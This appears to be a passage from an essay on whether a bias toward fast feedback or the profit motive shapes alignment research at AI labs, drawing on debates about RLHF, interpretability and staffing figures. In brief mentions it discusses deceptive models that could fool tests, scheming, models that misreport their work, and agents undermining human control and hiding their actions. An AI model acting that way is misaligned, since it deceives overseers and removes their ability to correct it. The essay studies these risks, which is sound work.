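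Other results are more modest. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Nanda and his co-authors made four changes to the training, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes the gains in capability as marginal. The oracles are also hard to evaluate, since an oracle might reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. To measure such tools better, Nanda and colleagues created WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions about the intermediate steps in a model's computation.

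Researchers at other labs work in a similar way. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to describe behaviours they had learned in fine-tuning, and achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. DeepMind did not abandon its older tools. Less than three weeks after announcing its change of direction, it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a large set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for outside researchers.

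This is a respectable record for a short period, and some of the work already protects a product. But most of the account comes from the people who chose the approach, and nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved with a more ambitious plan. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that projects to evaluate alignment are usually "either important or tractable, but not both". Automated audits are tractable, but it is unclear whether they matter for preventing an existential catastrophe. It seems very hard to build tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool, though they would matter enormously.

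### When each policy makes sense

Following fast feedback is the better policy when either result of a quick test would change researchers' minds. It also suits problems whose failures are visible and survivable, and improvements that accumulate from one model to the next. Slow work is better when no available test is informative, when a breakthrough would be worth far more than steady progress, or when too few people are working on the problem.

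A researcher doing slow work still needs a way to avoid wasting years. One speaker in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, suggests that research should either be empirically checkable or have a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful. Work on eliciting latent knowledge has such an argument, although it has no metric for progress.

Researchers can sometimes also wait. They had discussed evaluation awareness for years, but models didn't show it strongly enough to study properly until 2025. DeepMind's team would leave some problems until better test cases exist. Waiting saves researchers the effort of guessing about future models, but it's risky if the first good test case is already dangerous.

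The choice also depends on how much safety is needed. In the earlier example with ten years available, measurable work reliably produces 100 points, while the slow project produces 540 if it succeeds and 40 if it fails. If 100 points are enough, the team should choose measurable work despite its lower average, because the slow project has a 70% chance of falling short. If the world needs 200 points, measurable work will fall short, while the slow project has a 30% chance of producing enough. People who think alignment is very hard therefore have a reason to take long shots that others would consider reckless.

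### Choosing an approach and relying on it

A team can choose an approach just by comparing it with the alternatives, but to call it adequate, the team has to compare the likely result with what safety requires. Shah separates these questions in his exchange with Ngo. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could be what prevents a catastrophe, though they might not let anyone know in advance that the problem is solved. In an interview with Wiblin, he also says that researchers can already iterate on the main challenges, but that some risk will remain when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over.

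The distinction matters most when time is short. With three years left, the team in the example should choose measurable work, because 30 points are better than none. If safety requires 100 points, the best available choice still falls 70 short. With one year left, measurable work would still be the right choice, but it would produce only 10 points.

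## Can the bias be told apart from the profit motive?

A lab that chooses post-training because it is the best option available may also have a commercial reason to call it good enough. These reasons are hard to separate because the same work usually serves both. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic on supervising models, writes that many of the most visible problems with AI products are alignment problems. His comment appears in the discussion under Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research at the leading labs. A model that ignores instructions or misreports its work is a worse product, so a lab that fixes those faults gets both a better score and a better product.

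Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of answers, is the clearest example. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The people OpenAI hired to compare answers preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. This comparison may overstate InstructGPT's advantage, because OpenAI had trained it on the same kind of ratings. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also concluded that a real chatbot needed RLHF, although he had first expected it not to work.

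### Four kinds of alignment work

To tell the bias apart from the profit motive, we need examples of work that gives fast feedback but isn't profitable, or that is profitable despite slow feedback. In the table, "profitable" means the work directly makes a product better or cheaper. The line between profitable and unprofitable work isn't sharp, because almost any safety work can also help a company indirectly, by attracting staff or reassuring regulators.

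| Kind of work | Example | What legibility bias predicts | What commercial incentive predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and profitable | RLHF | Too much effort and trust | Too much effort and trust |
| Fast and unprofitable | Audits of models with planted faults | Too much effort and trust, even among people with nothing to sell | Little effort from companies |
| Slow and profitable | Supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check | Too little effort | Heavy investment despite the wait |
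| Slow and unprofitable | Theory on eliciting latent knowledge | Too little effort | Too little effort |

We can't use RLHF or the theoretical work to choose between the two explanations, because both predict the same thing there. Audits of planted faults are more useful. A company interested only in its product would have had little reason to run the hidden-objective audit described earlier, so the fact that Anthropic ran it counts somewhat against a purely commercial explanation. But it doesn't show legibility bias, which would lead Anthropic to put too much effort into such audits or trust them too much.

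Supervising models on hard-to-check tasks could be very valuable commercially. Ngo thinks it may be the next big bottleneck for AI capabilities, since a lab that could grade such tasks could also train models on them. Jan Leike's team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on this problem despite the slow feedback. That fits the commercial explanation, but the team also had a safety reason to do so.

Legibility bias and the profit motive would both lead a lab to release a model with good scores, so the GPT-4o update doesn't help tell them apart. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits legibility bias better than a wish for immediate profit, though the company may also have feared that another incident would cost more than a delay.

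### Researchers with nothing to sell

Nonprofit, academic and publicly funded researchers offer another test of legibility bias, and there are signs that it affects what they work on. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Alice and Bob choose their research problems during a training programme or a short grant, before any company has hired them. Wentworth mainly blames recruitment by student clubs, which, like the grantmakers, have no AI model to sell. The clubs belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He says they supply the field with undergraduates who lack the background to make headway on its hardest problems, and he would rather recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD.

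A commenter on *What just happened?* describes a similar pattern in AI control, which tries to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned. Small grants and training programmes lead newcomers to start building "on Day 3". The commenter thinks they might do better spending six weeks reading and thinking about why the research matters, then two weeks writing proposals. Newcomers may also underestimate how open their mentors would be to this plan. If so, they are rushing to meet a demand for quick results that their mentors would happily relax.

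The behavioural scientists who kept running studies that were too small had no product to sell either, but they did have careers, and journals rewarded a steady supply of papers. Studying researchers who have no profit motive therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback itself.

Nonprofits also have some incentive to do commercially valuable work. In early 2023, the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. The ideas looked easy, but the group chose not to publish them and worked on theory instead. Jan Kulveit, a member of the group, says it then had trouble keeping people and getting funding, although its funding has grown since the start of 2026. He thinks the group might have become richer and more famous if it had pursued the other ideas. Its difficulties could reflect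 a preference for quick results, a preference for work that companies value, or both.

Some nonprofit researchers choose slow work. Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, then left to do theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center. His move is consistent with commercial pressure having held slow work back, but one career is weak evidence about a whole field.

### Staffing and publication figures

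Comparing how companies and other employers divide their staff between work with fast feedback and work with slow feedback would give better evidence. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Non-technical work, including governance and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500 over the same period. Much of that work has slow, ambiguous results and improves no product, so neither quick feedback nor profit can fully explain where people work.

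*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) breaks the technical field down by research agenda. It estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Google DeepMind's team adopted. That is 5% to 10% of the technical field if the other estimate, of 600 for the whole field, is right. The review says the tools from this work can have "immediate, measurable impact".

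These figures are too rough to test the prediction. The review's compilers spent about two hours on each agenda, and the entry on pragmatic interpretability doesn't separate companies from other employers. Its list of names includes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so it can't serve as a list of full-time staff. If companies employed 20 of the people working on this agenda, their share could be anywhere from a third (20 of 60) to two-thirds (20 of 30).

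The total of 600 is also uncertain. The analyst made an intuitive guess for each organisation from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader was surprised by how few technical safety researchers the total included at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another thinks the analysis misses dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work.

Counting papers instead of people would miss the work that companies don't publish. Marks says he publishes less of his work than he used to because some of it applies familiar techniques to Anthropic's own training system, some would reveal confidential details, and some makes models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues to publish it. Suppose a company completes 80 projects on post-training and 20 on interpretability, but publishes 10% of the first group and 80% of the second. It will publish 8 papers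 on post-training and 16 on interpretability. Someone counting papers would conclude that it did twice as much interpretability as post-training, when it did a quarter as much.

Benchmarks may offer a cleaner comparison. One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* says that about half the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with general capabilities. The others are just as quick to run, but their scores don't rise as automatically when models improve. If companies worked hard on both kinds, quick feedback would look like the stronger influence. If companies concentrated on the highly correlated benchmarks while nonprofits worked on both kinds, the profit motive would look stronger. The comparison would be imperfect, since customers may value some behaviour that has little to do with general capability.

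### Why interpretability became popular

Interpretability's popularity is a useful test for separating the bias from the profit motive, because for years the field gave researchers quick scores but did little for products. One online exchange set out the rival explanations. It began with an essay that compared interpretability to the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak and developed technology for landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon that resembles the technology for landing one on a Soviet city. The essay argued that interpretability similarly attracts support because companies can use it to find inefficiencies in their models, while the researchers believe they are working only on safety. As evidence, it quoted the developers of Hyena, an efficient language model design, who had used interpretability-based tests.

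One participant replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway. This participant thinks people like the field because they can make progress on well-defined projects with a tight feedback loop, whereas most other research that might help with very advanced AI offers no such progress and is miserable to do. The participant often criticises alignment researchers for working on whatever is easiest to make progress on, but thinks a hidden commercial motive isn't needed to explain why they do it.

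The space programme was also a doubtful example. Another participant pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, while a similar amount went on spacecraft, which have little use in a nuclear attack. NASA also tended to adapt existing military rockets rather than develop new ones that the military could use. Others replied that satellites had military uses, and that a wish to impress neutral countries may have mattered more than either.

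The essay's author conceded that interpretability is popular in large part, and perhaps mainly, because its projects are clean and accessible. That doesn't rule out commercial influence. Another participant suggested that young researchers choose interpretability because it also prepares them for well-paid jobs in machine learning. On this account, companies sponsor junior positions because they know how to judge the work and hope that some trainees will move on to capabilities work, so ease of judgement and commercial value would both matter. A third participant doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers for this reason.

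The same sceptic guessed, partly from personal experience, that direct commercial value accounts for less than half the funding of company teams that focus on preventing AI takeover. Nobody in the exchange had figures to test this guess. But interpretability attracted many researchers before it had obvious commercial uses, such as the probes that now help protect Gemini. This favours the explanation based on feedback. A company might have invested early because it expected such uses, but that is less likely to explain why students and academics also worked on interpretability.

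### A theory that permits racing

Wentworth gives a different explanation for what happens at the top of a lab. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI but needs a safety strategy, either as political cover or because he is sincerely worried and prone to rationalising. Sam consults two experts, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Paul's view could be loosely interpreted as allowing it. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the lab is even more favourable to racing than Paul's own.

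Wentworth's story uses the names of Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, but it is hypothetical and isn't evidence about any of them. It is useful mainly because it separates two things a lab might want from a theory of alignment. A lab with legibility bias wants quick results, while the chief executive in the story wants permission to continue. He would happily adopt a slow theory that let him continue, and would avoid a quick one that implied he should stop.

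Some labs do rely on an idea of this slower kind, that future AI systems will do much of the alignment research. A lab can keep building more capable models while it pursues this plan, but it can't fully test the plan until those future systems exist. The plan's popularity therefore fits Wentworth's explanation better than one based on quick feedback. But labs can test automated researchers on today's problems within hours, as Chen and colleagues did, and those results may be part of the plan's appeal.

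### Motivated reasoning

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, draws on real events to make a related argument that alignment researchers at the three leading labs did a lot to advance AI capabilities. At each lab, people who considered themselves alignment researchers helped build large language models and then applied RLHF to them. Some said that safety research needed more capable models to study. In 2021 Anthropic described building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly, although it had to build the assistant before there was one to align.

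Ngo's account of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet, shows how he thinks the reasoning worked. He remembers a colleague arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and this argument helped persuade several researchers who cared about alignment to join the project. WebGPT's question-and-answer format and much of its code then went into ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

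Researchers also argued that making progress early was safer. If a lot of computing power accumulated before anyone learned to use it well, a later discovery could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, so it might be better to use up the easy gains now. Ngo objects that people could use this argument to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, because they could always imagine a worse history in which they had held back. He thinks the desire for money, prestige and influence then determined which imagined history people found convincing, and he applies this criticism to his own decision to join OpenAI.

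If Ngo is right, profit and status did most of their damage where feedback was poor. Nobody could check what would have happened without WebGPT, so people were free to believe what suited them. Legibility bias works the other way round, since it gives too much weight to results that are clear. **A lab could suffer from both, overrating its benchmark scores while believing convenient stories about everything the benchmarks don't cover.**

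### Replies to Ngo

Christiano, whom Ngo criticises more than most, had already defended his work on RLHF by arguing that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT comparison, though he accepts that the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of RLHF. Ngo softened his position after learning that Yudkowsky, one of the strongest critics of the labs, had praised an early OpenAI paper on human feedback because the researchers had measured how far they could push the method before it broke down. Ngo said this made the work look more like a reasonable bet that had turned out badly. Yudkowsky's praise also shows that someone with no stake in OpenAI could value a clear measurement.

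In a longer reply, Marks agrees that he would probably have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices made things worse. But he doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did, because Ngo counts the ways alignment research sped up AI without carefully estimating the research's benefits. Marks also thinks Ngo undervalues legible progress. He argues that practical applications help researchers find out which insights are real, and that people who rely on their own sense of what is profound are likely to fall for intellectual fads. He sees RLHF as a necessary starting point, since researchers can't tell whether a more complicated method helps until they have tried the simple one.

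Ngo and Marks disagree mainly about how the demand for results affects researchers. Ngo thinks it drew them towards work that helped companies, whereas Marks thinks they would fool themselves more without it. Both could be right about different work. A practical test can expose a useless interpretability method, as DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders suggests, but it can't show whether the world would have been safer if ChatGPT had come out two years later.

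A researcher who worked at OpenAI at the time agreed that Ngo had described real patterns, but said they didn't describe his own reasoning. The researcher recalls telling colleagues that the case for WebGPT was weak. Another reader pointed out to Ngo that his criticisms have won him attention and respect, so he may be following his own incentives. Accusations of motivated reasoning can explain only so much, because they are easy to make and hard to disprove.

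Christiano's latest views are better evidence of his confidence in methods like RLHF than his earlier choice of research. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), he writes that he doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also warns that training agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control and hide what they did. So although he helped pioneer RLHF, the standard example of fast and profitable alignment work, he did not come to believe that such methods were enough.

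### Does competition make it worse?

Commercial pressure could also weaken the streetlight effect. In the gem experiment, players were less drawn to the known option when they had to compete for the same gems. For example, suppose five people can each take a known project worth 50 or try an unknown one worth 30 on average, and people who choose the same project split its value equally. If all five take the known project, they get 10 each, so any one of them would do better on average by trying an unknown one.

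AI companies have a similar reason to look for products that their rivals don't have. This reason is weaker for alignment, because a safety method doesn't lose value when several labs use it. A lab that discovers a better method may gain little if customers can't tell that its models are safer. A race also rewards speed, so a lab that expects a rival to release a model next month has less reason to start a three-year project. The experiment shows that competition doesn't always make people settle for the obvious option, but the AI industry may lack the conditions that made competition helpful there.

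### When both causes are present

The claim of bias starts from a difference in feedback speed that is itself partly a result of commercial incentives. Companies have paid for the computing power, user testing and automated graders that make post-training quick to assess. If customers cared as much about scheming as about helpful answers, companies would probably have spent more on measuring it, although no budget could make a successful schemer easy to recognise.

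Quick scores can also help people reach a conclusion that profit already favours, because a number is easier to defend than an impression. But a bad score makes a release harder to defend. Fast feedback should therefore strengthen the effect of profit mainly when the tests miss the faults that matter, and weaken that effect when the tests catch them.

In a hypothetical experiment, players judge whether an option is good enough, as in the test of confidence proposed earlier, but some also earn a bonus each time they approve one. The table shows how far players' confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, in percentage points.

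| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Slow scores | 0 | 10 |
| Fast scores | 5 | 25 |

Fast scores alone add 5 points of error and the bonus alone adds 10, but together they add 25. Slowing the scores would therefore remove 15 points, and withdrawing the bonus would remove 20. Because 15 and 20 add up to more than 25, no single percentage can describe fast feedback's share of the error. Money could be to blame for most of a lab's overconfidence even if fast feedback also has an effect of its own.

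The claim that feedback misleads labs without any profit motive depends on the 5 in that table, and no study has measured the real figure. The popularity of interpretability and the pressures on newly funded researchers suggest that quick feedback explains a fair amount of what people choose to work on. There is much less reason to think that quick feedback alone makes them overconfident. The overconfident verdicts we know most about came from companies with something to sell, and some of the people who did most to develop the fast methods doubt that those methods are enough.
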